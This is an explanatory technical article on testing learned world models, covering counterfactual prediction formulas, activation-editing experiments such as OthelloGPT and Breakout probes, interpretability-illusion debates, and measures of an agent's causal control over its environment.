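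The rule can be useful even when nobody knows the true coupling. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, hiding the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Standard evaluation rated the policy above the one that had treated the patients, though it was much worse. The Gumbel-max estimate overrated the policy just as much, but it paired each observed course of treatment with a counterfactual one. This pairing identified the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, which exposed the missing variable.

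### The observed outcome plus a predicted difference

*Counterfactual World Models* takes a different approach and asks when physics itself supplies the coupling. Let μ(s, a) be an ordinary world model's prediction of the average next state. If the agent took action a and the next state was s′, the paper estimates the outcome of another action a* as

ŝ(a*) = s′ + μ(s, a*) − μ(s, a)

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the chance events, so the model is used only to estimate the effect of changing the action. This estimate requires two predictions from an existing model and no further training. In the corridor, a right move from square 4 leads on average to square 5.25, and a left move leads to 3.25. If red landed on 6 after moving right, the estimate for a left move is 6 + 3.25 − 5.25 = 4, which is correct in the first version and one square off in the second.

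To see when the formula is exact, write Δ for the true difference between the two outcomes in this episode. With exact averages, the estimate minus the truth is

[μ(s, a*) − μ(s, a)] − Δ

The bracket is the average of Δ, so the formula is exact if Δ does not depend on the chance events. Otherwise, its mean squared error is the variance of Δ. The formula is exact whenever the next state is a sum m(s, a) + q(s, ε), with the action in one term and the disturbance ε in the other. The paper also proves that no other rule is exact in every world of this kind.

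The *interaction ratio*, ρ, is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of the alternative outcome. The formula is better than ignoring what happened and predicting the average when ρ is below 1, and worse when ρ is above 1. In the first corridor, ρ is 0. In the second, Δ has variance 1/2 and the outcome of a left move has variance 3/16, so ρ is 8/3.

Few physical systems are exactly additive, but many are nearly so over a short time. A boat's engine and a current push it as separate forces. Each affects the other's contribution only by first moving the boat to a place where the current is different, and that takes time. Over a step of duration h, the next state is

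s′ = s + h·v(s, a) + h·w(s, ε) + R

where v is the action's push, w is the disturbance's push, and R collects everything else. Suppose the root-mean-square size of R is at most Ch² for some constant C. Taking the difference between two actions cancels the term with w and leaves two remainders, so the formula's root-mean-square error is at most 2Ch². If different disturbances move the state measurably apart, the variance they cause is of order h², while the squared error is of order h⁴, so ρ shrinks at least as fast as h².

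No method with only unpaired recordings and one observed outcome can achieve a better worst-case rate, or even a smaller leading constant. But the bound isn't enough to calculate how short a step must be, because that depends on C, which cannot be determined from recordings.

### What the correction gained in simulation

The paper tested the formula on pictures from simulators of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a device carrying liquid. A hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target, affected each step. The world models trained on 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator and predicted features from three frozen image encoders. The true counterfactuals came from branches with the same state and disturbance, which the models never received in training. The table gives the share of variance in quantities such as joint angles that each method explained. A negative figure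 means the method did worse than always predicting the overall average.

| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46% |
| Exact average from the simulator, without the outcome | 49–51% |
| Observed outcome, copied unchanged | 7–44% |
| Formula, with the outcome of a different disturbance | −15% to 6% |
| Formula, applied to the image features | 73–94% |
| Formula, applied to the physical quantities | 86–96% |

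No model can do better than the second row without the observed outcome, so the gain cannot come from better prediction. The fourth row shows that the outcome has to come from the same event. The method in the last row needs a separate readout trained on frames labelled with the physical state, whereas the method in the fifth row corrects the features without such labels.

The size of the gain partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers set the disturbances to cause about half of the variance, and most were offsets added to the command, which suits the formula. An underwater vehicle was harder, and the formula explained 71–74% there with the standard amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much.

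The correction also made it easier to find, in hindsight, a command that would have reached a goal under the disturbance that had occurred. The corrected model succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the same model without knowledge of the outcome. A planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. For later steps, the observed error was useful only if the disturbance persisted. When each step had a new disturbance, carrying the error forward changed success by between −4 and +6 percentage points.

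### Where the correction fails

The formula fails when a disturbance scales the command. Suppose a motor delivers its full command on average but only 80% of it today. A command of 10 moves the robot by 8. A command of −10 would have moved it by −8, but the formula gives 8 − 10 − 10 = −12, which is further off than the plain average of −10. Shorter steps don't help, because the error shrinks no faster than the movement. In the robot hand, a fault of this type brought ρ to about 2. The formula explained about −12% of the variance in the physical quantities, compared with 41–42% for the world model alone.

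The correction's other main failure is with contacts. A small disturbance can decide whether a pusher touches a block, so the effect of changing the action differs greatly between events. For three measures of a block's velocity, the formula explained 5.6%, −15.5% and −44.4% of the variance, even with exact averages from the simulator. Predictions that ignored the outcome explained between 20% and 39%, so a better world model would not have fixed the correction.

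ρ also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the underwater vehicle, ρ was 0 for the sine of its pitch angle and 1.67 for the cosine, under the same physics. For a boat in a uniform current, ρ was 2.13 in raw pixels, although the formula is exact for the boat's position. In pixels, adding the difference between two average pictures leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat.

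If recorded outcomes are more spread out under one action than another, as with a worn motor and commands of different sizes, the disturbance must interact with the action. Equal spreads don't rule out an interaction. Both actions have the same spread in the second corridor, where the formula does worse than the average.

### One inferred situation for all actions

Yang and colleagues designed WhatIf for robots that handle objects, where contacts are common. The model infers a single *situation* from the recorded step, consisting of lasting properties such as mass and friction, plus that step's chance events. It then simulates every candidate action in this situation, building a new graph for each action of which objects affect which. If a robot pushed a red block into a blue one, the graph has links from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue one. If the robot had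 grasped the red block instead, the second link might disappear.

Like the residual formula, WhatIf adds a predicted difference to the observed outcome, but it calculates that difference for the inferred situation instead of averaging over all situations. If mass and friction determine whether a push reaches the second block, the average difference may be wrong in every case, while the difference for the right situation is exact. An object that neither action affects keeps its observed outcome.

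The coupling now depends on the model having inferred the right situation and learned how each action uses it. Yang and colleagues add a round-trip check to the training. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation back from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. This catches a model whose inferred situation changes with the action, but it cannot catch every relabelling. Suppose the true outcome is U under both actions, and a model generates U under one and −U under the other, with U drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. From an observed outcome of 2 under the first action, the model predicts −2 for the second, infers U = 2 from that, and recovers 2, so it passes the check even though the correct prediction for the second action is also 2. Paired branches from a simulator would expose the error, and Yang and colleagues include them as optional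 training data. Their paper describes experiments but reports no results, so it does not establish whether WhatIf handles contacts better than the simpler formula.

The term "counterfactual world model" also names an unrelated computer vision method, introduced in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023). In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues train a network to complete a video frame from the whole previous frame and a tenth of the new one. They then edit a few patches, for example shifting one sideways, and treat whatever moves with it as part of the same object. The method doesn't infer a disturbance from an observed outcome and then hold it fixed under another action.

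### Which tests need the same chance events

Many tests need only the average outcome of each action, because the average difference between outcomes equals the difference between their averages, however the random events in the two branches are coupled. Sharing random numbers between branches makes these tests more precise without changing the quantity they estimate. Other tests depend on how often the two actions lead to different outcomes under the same chance events.

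| Question | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| Does the action change the outcome on average? | Averages |
| Which action has the highest expected reward? | Averages |
| How likely is a collision under this action? | The outcome probabilities for that action |
| Would another action have prevented this collision? | The same chance events |
| How often would switching actions make things worse? | The same chance events |
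| Was this failure a bad decision or bad luck? | The same chance events |

The fifth question shows how much two worlds with identical probabilities can differ. Suppose every gust lowers the agent's score by one point, so left and right moves each lower it by a quarter of a point on average. In the first corridor, switching from right to left never makes the outcome worse. In the second, one time in four the switch causes a gust that would not otherwise have struck, and it avoids a gust just as often. This difference doesn't matter if the agent's only goal is a high average score, but it does matter under a safety rule that limits how often a switch causes harm.

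To score a world model on the last three questions, a tester must give it the observed outcome and state the source of the true coupling. This is usually a reference simulator that keeps the chance events fixed, as in the strict counterfactual branches of *CG-World*. Outside a simulator, a tester can sometimes try two actions while the same disturbance, such as a constant load on a robot arm, persists. If the disturbance was a single gust that has already passed, the tester has to rely on knowledge of how the wind acts.

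## Editing the model's hidden state

The tests described so far change the environment, the action or the random numbers. They show whether a world model predicts the right outcome, but not which part of its hidden state the prediction depends on. To find out, a tester can edit the model's activations while keeping its inputs the same, and check whether the predictions change as they would if the environment had changed.

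Work of this kind usually starts with a probe. Even if a probe decodes the last action from a corridor model's memory without error, the model may not use that information. The action was one of the model's inputs, so its memory may just contain a leftover trace of it, while the part of the network that predicts blue's next move relies on blue's previous move instead. That shortcut works perfectly on recordings in which each episode repeats one action.

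An edit can separate the two cases. Suppose blue is on square 7 and the last action was −1. The tester changes the memory so that the probe reads +1. If the model uses this record, it should now predict blue on square 8 instead of square 6, and its prediction for red should stay the same. If the prediction for blue doesn't change, the model probably gets its information from somewhere else. If the prediction for red changes too, the edit has altered more than the record of the last action.

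### Three kinds of edit

A *probe-direction edit* shifts the activations h along the weight vector w of a linear probe. The probe estimates a variable as w·h + b, where b is a constant.

1. Record h in many situations, together with the variable's true value.
2. Fit w and b.
3. Run the model to the moment of interest and replace h with h + αŵ, where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1 and α is the size of the push.
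4. Let the rest of the network run, and compare its predictions with those of an unedited run.

An *activation transplant*, also called activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with a language model that completes sentences about landmarks.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
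2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activations.
3. See whether the completion changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

A transplant carries over everything that differs between the two runs, so they should differ only in the variable under test. The transplant also has to be partial, because copying the whole memory of a recurrent model just turns one run into the other. Similarly, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that for inputs of equal length, copying every position of one transformer layer has exactly the same effect as switching the input. Such a copy can't show where in the layer the variable is.

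A *subspace edit* transplants only the part of the activations that lies along one or a few directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the edited activations are

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The direction can be learned, usually with distributed alignment search, which Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

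1. Write down a simple causal model of the task, such as the corridor's rules, and choose one of its variables.
2. For many pairs of runs, use the causal model to work out the correct output for the base run if that variable had its value from the source run.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the directions until the edited network produces those outputs.
4. Measure how often the edit gives the correct output on new pairs.

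### One tile in Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on lists of moves and then edited single tiles in its internal representation of the board. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A single disc can therefore determine whether several moves are legal.

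The network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new, randomly generated games. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised the games. A small nonlinear probe predicted the contents of a tile with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

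They edited the board as follows:

1. Give the network part of a game and use the probe to read the board from the activations at the latest move.
2. Choose one tile and its new contents, for example changing E6 from white to black.
3. Adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reports the new board. (A nonlinear probe has no single direction to push along.)
4. Let the next layer run, edit its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
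5. If the edited board allows N legal moves, compare them with the network's N most probable moves. Count each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error.

The fourth step matters because later layers also use the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one example from Li and colleagues, the edited disc returned to its old colour after the next layer, and repeated edits were needed to make the change last.

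"Emergent World Representations" tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. After the edits, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for its unedited predictions scored against the same edited boards. Because the rules of Othello determine the correct moves, independently of the probe, the test compares the network's predictions with the true outcome of each edit. The results are strong evidence that the network uses the board that the probe reads. They are weaker evidence about how the network uses that board, because the best results required overriding five layers in a row, including the last one before the output.

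Li and colleagues also edited each tile in turn and measured how far the probability of the network's top-ranked move fell. For the network trained on random legal games, the tiles that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. For a network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

### Two sets of rules in one network

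*MetaOthello* extends the experiment to networks that learn two games at once. Its edits are simpler because a linear probe is enough when tiles are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. To change a tile, the researchers add the probe's vector for the new contents at all eight layers.

In a variant called NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. When a network had learned classic Othello and one of these variants, a probe fitted to one game could edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. The network therefore seems to store both games' boards in much the same format.

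A third variant keeps the classic rules but scrambles the names of the moves. The researchers gave the network classic games and applied one fixed rotation to its activations at a single layer. At any layer except the last, the rotation made the network predict the moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly.

The network also needs a record of which game is being played, because many sequences of moves are legal in both the classic game and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. A probe could read the probability of each game from layers 5 to 8 with about 90% accuracy. But shifting the activations towards NoMidFlip had a large effect on the predicted moves only at layer 5, perhaps because the network had already used this information by layer 6.

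The researchers traced this record to a short path through layers 4 and 5, which includes one of layer 5's attention heads (units that move information between positions in the sequence). They then edited the path in sequences that were legal in both games. Of the probability the unedited network gave to moves legal in exactly one of the two games, 48% went to the classic game's moves. Pushing the path towards the classic game raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. As a control, they pushed the next most important head in layer 5 along its own learned direction, which did not change the share.

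In the network trained on the classic game and DelFlank, editing layer 5 had almost no effect, while editing layer 2 or 3 had a large one. A failed edit is evidence only about the location and direction tested, so a tester who had tried only layer 5 would have been wrong to conclude that this network had no usable record of the game.

### Pushing the ball in Breakout

Unlike OthelloGPT, which predicts moves, the two world models that Zhang (2026) probed in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* predict the frames of an Atari game. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, and DIAMOND is a diffusion model. The table gives the best R² of linear probes on Breakout. An R² of 1 is a perfect reading.

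| Variable | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle | 0.9994 | 1.0000 | 0.9989 |
| Score | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9998 |

A linear probe can recover the paddle and the score from the pixels, so finding them in the activations is weak evidence of what the models have learned. The ball's position is stronger evidence, because a linear probe cannot recover it from the pixels. In Pong, probes recovered the ball's position from both models' activations with an R² of at least 0.95.

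Zhang then pushed the activations in layer 5 of IRIS along the probes' directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities of the next codes using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In the results reported for Breakout, the size of the push correlated with the size of the change at 0.96 or higher for every variable. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

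The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any direction would produce one like it. For a small push of size α, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c α²

where c depends on the direction and is 0 only if the push has no effect to this order. If the sizes of the pushes are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97, whatever the value of c. Zhang reports 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. The divergences were small (0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle at a push of 40), so the approximation is probably reasonable here, and a random direction could be expected to score about as well.

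The measure also doesn't account for the direction of the change. The correlation could be just as high if a push meant to move the ball right moved it left, or disturbed the bricks instead.

Zhang does not report two useful controls. The first is to push the same activations equally far in random directions. If pushing them in the ball's direction has no larger effect, there is no reason to think that direction special. The second, more important control is to compare the edited prediction with what the game produces after the same change. The tester would move the ball in the game itself by the distance that the edited activations imply, let the game draw the next frame, and turn that frame into codes. The edited prediction should be closer to these codes than the unedited prediction is, and the predicted paddle should stay where it was.

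The difference between ball and paddle is also hard to interpret. The paddle push changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball push, which Zhang suggests may mean that the model relies more on the paddle. But the two pushes were the same size in activation space, and a push of size α changes a probe's reading by α‖w‖, which differs between probes. The same push might therefore correspond to a large movement of the paddle and a tiny movement of the ball. A fairer comparison would use pushes that move both objects by the same number of pixels.

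### One edit and twelve free steps

If an edit changes a world model's record of a ball's velocity, the ball should follow the new path for as long as the model can predict it, not only in the next prediction. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using both kinds of control that Zhang's experiment lacked.

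The simulator deterministically moves two discs around a square arena, where they bounce off the walls and each other. The world model is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers. It receives slightly noisy positions and velocities during the first five steps and once more when the edit is made, usually at step 7. In the main experiments, half of the training sequences contain a sudden change in one component of one disc's velocity, the same kind of change that the edits are meant to produce.

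The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model 1,024 pairs of histories that are identical until one velocity component changes at step 7. Subtract the two memories in each pair.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences, using singular value decomposition. Keep the first r of them, where r is called the rank.
3. Fit a linear map with a constant term that takes the discs' state and the requested change in velocity and returns r numbers, one for each direction.
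4. In a new case, run the model on the unchanged history, calculate the r numbers and add the resulting patch to the memory once.
5. Let the model run for 12 more steps without observations or further edits. Compare the result with the simulator's, started from the edited velocity.

In a new case, the map doesn't use the memory the model would have had after observing the change, because the edit would then merely copy the answer.

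Liu and Chen first checked that the models could predict the altered paths when given the new velocity as an ordinary observation. Without this check, a failed edit might only mean that the model predicts badly. They then scored each edit on five measures: the edited velocity, derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the error over the 12 steps, the variables the edit should not have changed, and consistency with the simulator's physics. A case passed only if all five were within limits fixed in advance. A model had to pass at least 80% of cases in runs without collisions and at least 80% in runs with them. It also needed acceptable median scores and controls.

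Ranks 1 and 2 failed on the three models used for development. Rank 4 was the smallest that passed on at least two of them. Liu and Chen then froze the procedure and trained three new models, having decided beforehand that at least two had to pass. Each new model had its own directions and map.

| New model | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | pass |
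| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | fail |

The replication therefore succeeded under the rule, although one model missed the 80% requirement in runs without collisions. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models. Edits meant for the other disc or another moment also failed to produce the intended result.

These controls matter because the limits are generous. The requested changes in velocity were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, and without collisions the tolerance for the edited velocity was about 0.14 to 0.16. A perfect model that received no edit would stay within this tolerance for the two smaller changes, and within the other limits too unless a disc hit a wall. If the three sizes were equally common, this unedited model would pass about two thirds of the cases without collisions, not far below the third model's 71.1%. The percentages therefore overstate how precise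 the edits are, though the generous limits don't explain why the correct edit succeeded where random ones failed.

The directions and map fitted at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, under the same two-out-of-three rule. They also worked when Liu and Chen requested changes to both components of a disc's velocity, although they had fitted the map only to changes in one. A typical model that had never been trained on such double changes passed 90.1% of cases with the edit and 97.0% when it observed the new velocity directly.

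Patching the four directions is enough to start the new path, but the velocity change soon spreads beyond them. In a linear approximation of the network, only 1.6% of the patch's effect, measured by its squared size, was still within the four directions one step later. The rest had spread through the other 188 dimensions of the memory, so continuing the path involves the whole memory.

Liu and Chen's edits to position failed. They tried to shift one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 in the three development models. Judged only on the accuracy of the predicted paths, the edits would have passed at every distance, but so would a random edit or no edit. The test also required the correct edit to be distinguishable from one aimed at the wrong disc, and none of the three models met that requirement, probably because the requested changes were too small. Without a collision, a disc that starts 0.20 off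 course stays 0.20 off course, but a velocity change of 0.264 shifts it by 0.264 × 0.25 × 12 = 0.79 after 12 steps of length 0.25.

Liu and Chen claim only that they found a compact way to enter a changed trajectory. They don't claim that the model's state has four dimensions, that the four directions correspond to physical quantities, or that position is missing from the memory. Their tests cover one architecture, two objects, numerical observations and 12 steps. Every action was zero, so the study doesn't show how a model handles an agent's actions. They also didn't test the four-number edit on models trained only on ordinary trajectories, so such edits may depend on training with sudden velocity changes.

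### Editing a rule instead of a state

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, edited a transformer's record of a causal rule rather than part of the current state, such as a tile or a velocity. They generated text from 59,049 causal models with four variables, V1 to V4. Each variable is a weighted sum of the earlier ones plus a constant and some noise, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Some strings describe the results of interventions on a particular causal model, and others give the answers to counterfactual questions about it.

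For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text contained no counterfactual answers. The transformer answered counterfactual questions about these models with an average error of 0.016 in the predicted mean, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. The training text described interventions and gave counterfactual answers for the other causal models, so this result doesn't contradict Pearl's hierarchy.

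Linear decoders could read many of the weights from the transformer's activations, most reliably from about layer 5 onwards. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then adjusted the activations in layer 3 until the decoded V1-to-V2 weight changed from 0 to 1, meaning that V1 would now affect V2. The transformer's answers changed to match the exact solution for the altered causal model.

The exact solution is the right comparison because it doesn't depend on the decoder. But this is a single example, with no success rate over other weights and causal models. The decoder also read this weight at layer 3 with only about 40% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The edit may have worked through something the decoder barely detects, such as the code that identifies which causal model the question is about.

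### Activations that no input produces

An edit can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r, an edit can combine the first coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point. The resulting point is √2 r from the centre, outside the circle, although each coordinate is within its normal range.

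They also construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and is active only if the result is positive, which never happens for a natural input. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit computes 0.5 and becomes active. The network now outputs "A", entirely because of this unit, which plays no part in classifying natural inputs. A tester would probably conclude, wrongly, that the edit had revealed how the network recognises class A. Replacing the edited activations with the nearest mixture of real class A activations removes the effect.

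Grant and colleagues consider an unnatural activation harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part. For them, whether an edit is misleading also depends on what the tester wants to claim. They recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the edit in different contexts. In a toy task, they trained a subspace edit to stay close to natural activations, which reduced the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that a smaller distance reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

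The objection is stronger when the output is simple. In a network with two possible answers, an accidental pathway has a good chance of producing the expected one. It is much less likely to produce the complete list of legal moves on 1,000 different Othello boards, or the path of a disc through a collision. But Li and colleagues' unreachable boards never occur in play, so nobody can compare the edited activations with natural ones.

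### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues raise a related problem with subspace edits. Suppose a component has two activations, x and y, and only y affects the output. The pair (x, y) is (1, 0) in the source run and (−1, 0) in the base run. The value of x records the variable perfectly, while y is always 0. Transplanting both activations into the base run changes x to 1 but leaves y at 0, so the output stays the same.

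Now transplant only the part along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source and base runs differ by √2 along this direction, so the formula gives

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Now y is 1 and the output changes. The direction v combines a record that the network does not use with a normally dormant pathway. A search for directions that change the output can find such a direction and lead researchers to mistake it for the place where the network stores the variable.

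Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models, including in a component that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also describe a case where a subspace edit found a variable that the network does use, and they supported this finding with further experiments on how the network processes it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

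Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same arithmetic. In the example above, transplanting the part along (1, −1)/√2 instead gives (0, −1), which changes the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. One can say that the edit created a pathway, or that it separated two existing pathways that normally cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is general. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

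Editing a learned direction in a model's hidden state can change the output more than switching the entire input does, largely because of the training objective. When distributed alignment search trained a single direction in a small language model to make the desired answer as likely as possible, editing that direction changed the output three times as much as switching the input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the effect of switching the input removed most of the excess. Testers can guard against this problem by also transplanting the whole state at the same place and reporting both effects.

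This objection applies less to Liu and Chen's edit. Their directions come from differences between memories that the model produces by itself, and are fitted without regard to their effect on the predictions. Only the choice of rank depended on the model's behaviour.

### Maps that fit any network

The search for a subspace can also use a more flexible map between the network's activations and the variables of a causal model. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align almost any causal model with any network. In an extreme case, the activations still contain the whole input, and the edit can succeed because the map itself computes the answer that the causal model requires and replaces the activations with ones that produce it.

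Restricting the map to linear functions makes it less likely that the map itself learns the task, but doesn't rule it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network on the task, which suggests that the map has learned part of it. A tester can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network, where it should fail, and by testing the map on cases that differ from those used to fit it. Li and colleagues ran the untrained-network check for their nonlinear probe, but not for their edits. Liu and Chen's map from a request to a rank-4 patch has only 52 fitted numbers and worked for double changes absent from its fitting data, so it is unlikely to contain the discs' physics itself.

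### Effects guaranteed by the method

Some edits appear to succeed regardless of what the network has learned. Moving the hidden state a distance α along a linear probe's weight vector w always changes that probe's reading by α‖w‖, even if the rest of the network ignores the edited activations, so the reading only confirms that the edit took place. Reading the variable from a later layer with a different probe is a better check, because the information has to pass through part of the network first. But the later probe can still read something that the predictions don't use. The final test has to compare the network's predictions with the legal moves, the simulated path or another outcome that doesn't depend on the probe.

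A transplant can change a network's output as expected without showing that the network has an internal map. Suppose a transformer learns to continue routes through a city, written as lists of street corners. The next corner depends mainly on the last one in the list, and the network starts by looking up a fixed vector for each corner, called its embedding. If a tester transplants the activations at the last position from another route, the network will continue from the other route's corner. Transplanting only that corner's embedding, before any layer had computed anything, might have had the same effect.

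The tester should therefore transplant the embeddings first and credit the later layers only with any additional effect. Othello is less vulnerable to this problem, because the last move alone doesn't determine the board. *MetaOthello* checks its probes in a similar way, by fitting one to the raw list of moves. The probes on layers 1 to 4 identified the game no better than this baseline, so only the later layers had added anything. In IRIS, a probe on the encoder that turns frames into codes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83. The transformer's layers raised this only to 0.85, so an edit inside the transformer may be acting mostly on information that was already in its input.

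## Causal control: which changes a model credits to its own actions

A model's predictions can depend heavily on the action input and still be wrong about which changes the action causes. Finding such errors requires defining the action's effect in the reference simulator and measuring the same effect in the model.

An action has *causal control* over a variable if changing only that action changes the variable within a stated number of steps, called the horizon. In symbols, the agent's choice of action in state s controls a variable V within h steps if, for some pair of actions a and a′ and some k from 1 to h,

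P(Vₖ | s, do(a)) ≠ P(Vₖ | s, do(a′))

Here Vₖ is the variable's value k steps later. The later actions must be the same in both branches. Otherwise, a policy that reacts to the first change would add the effects of its later actions.

Suppose red is on square 4 of the corridor, blue is on square 7 and the last action was 0. A tester clones the state, gives one branch the action −1 and the other +1, then gives both 0. The table shows the positions without gusts.

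| | Red after −1 | Red after +1 | Blue after −1 | Blue after +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step later | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Two steps later | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Changing the action moves red by 2 squares after one step and blue by 2 squares after two steps. The action therefore controls only red at a horizon of one step and both bodies at a horizon of two, so a claim about whether the agent controls blue has to specify the horizon.

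Control also depends on the state. If red is on square 10, against the wall, choosing +1 instead of 0 doesn't change its next square.

### Correlation, predictability and reward

Suppose the recorded policy repeats its previous action 90% of the time and otherwise switches to one of the other two actions. Away from the walls, blue's move always equals the previous action, so it matches the current action on 90% of steps. Red's move matches the current action on only 75% of steps because of the gusts. Someone who judged control by how often moves match actions in the recordings would conclude that the agent steers blue more reliably than red.

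Changing a single action corrects this. If a tester clones the state in the middle of a run of +1s and chooses −1 instead, blue still moves right on that step and moves left only on the next one.

Control is also different from predictability. At a horizon of one step, the current action controls red and not blue, even though blue's next square follows exactly from the current state and red's depends partly on a gust. Control does not depend on reward either. Even if the agent earned a point for every gust, its actions would not affect the gusts.

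### Contingent regions of an Atari screen

An early measure of control came from Atari games. Developmental psychologists use the term *contingency awareness* for an infant's recognition that its actions affect what happens. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, turned it into a property of pixels. After a history h, the contingent region is

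C(h) = {(x, y) : oᵃ(x, y) ≠ oᵃ′(x, y) for some actions a and a′}

where oᵃ(x, y) is the colour of pixel (x, y) in the next observation if the agent takes action a. To find the region, they saved the emulator's state and loaded it again for each action, which is state cloning. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the region from the screen alone.

Averaged over 51 games, the classifier labeled 96.9% of pixels correctly. But it found 57.3% of the contingent pixels, and only 39.6% of the pixels it marked as contingent were correct. Few pixels usually respond to the action, so a classifier can have high accuracy while missing many of them. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the two low percentages to their use of 5-by-5 blocks, which blur the edges of the contingent region, but found the results good enough for tracking the player's figure.

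They also tried a version for environments that can't be saved and reloaded. It compares a learned model's predictions for different actions and marks each pixel where the predictions differ by more than a threshold. Its average accuracy was 91.9%, but the best threshold varied by game. It was 0.1 for Space Invaders and 10 for Beam Rider.

Contingent regions cover only the next observation, so in the corridor they would include the squares red could occupy next but never blue's. They can also include things other than the player's body, such as a missile the player has just fired.

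### Information between the action and the next state

A contingent region shows where an action matters but not how much. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to measure an agent's influence on one entity j, such as an object on a table, in a particular state s:

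Cⱼ(s) = I(S′ⱼ ; A | S = s)

S′ⱼ is the entity's next state and A is the action, drawn uniformly at random. The measure is 0 if the action does not affect the entity's next state.

Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the entity's next state depends on the action under at least one imposed policy, the agent has control. The random draw matters because independence rules out control only if the policy gives every action some chance of being chosen.

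For the corridor, the measure is 1.04 bits for red and 0 for blue. If we instead calculate the information from the recordings of the repetitive policy and leave the last action out of s, red still has 1.04 bits, but blue has 1.02. Blue's 1.02 bits come from a correlation rather than control, and either random actions or a complete state would correct the error.

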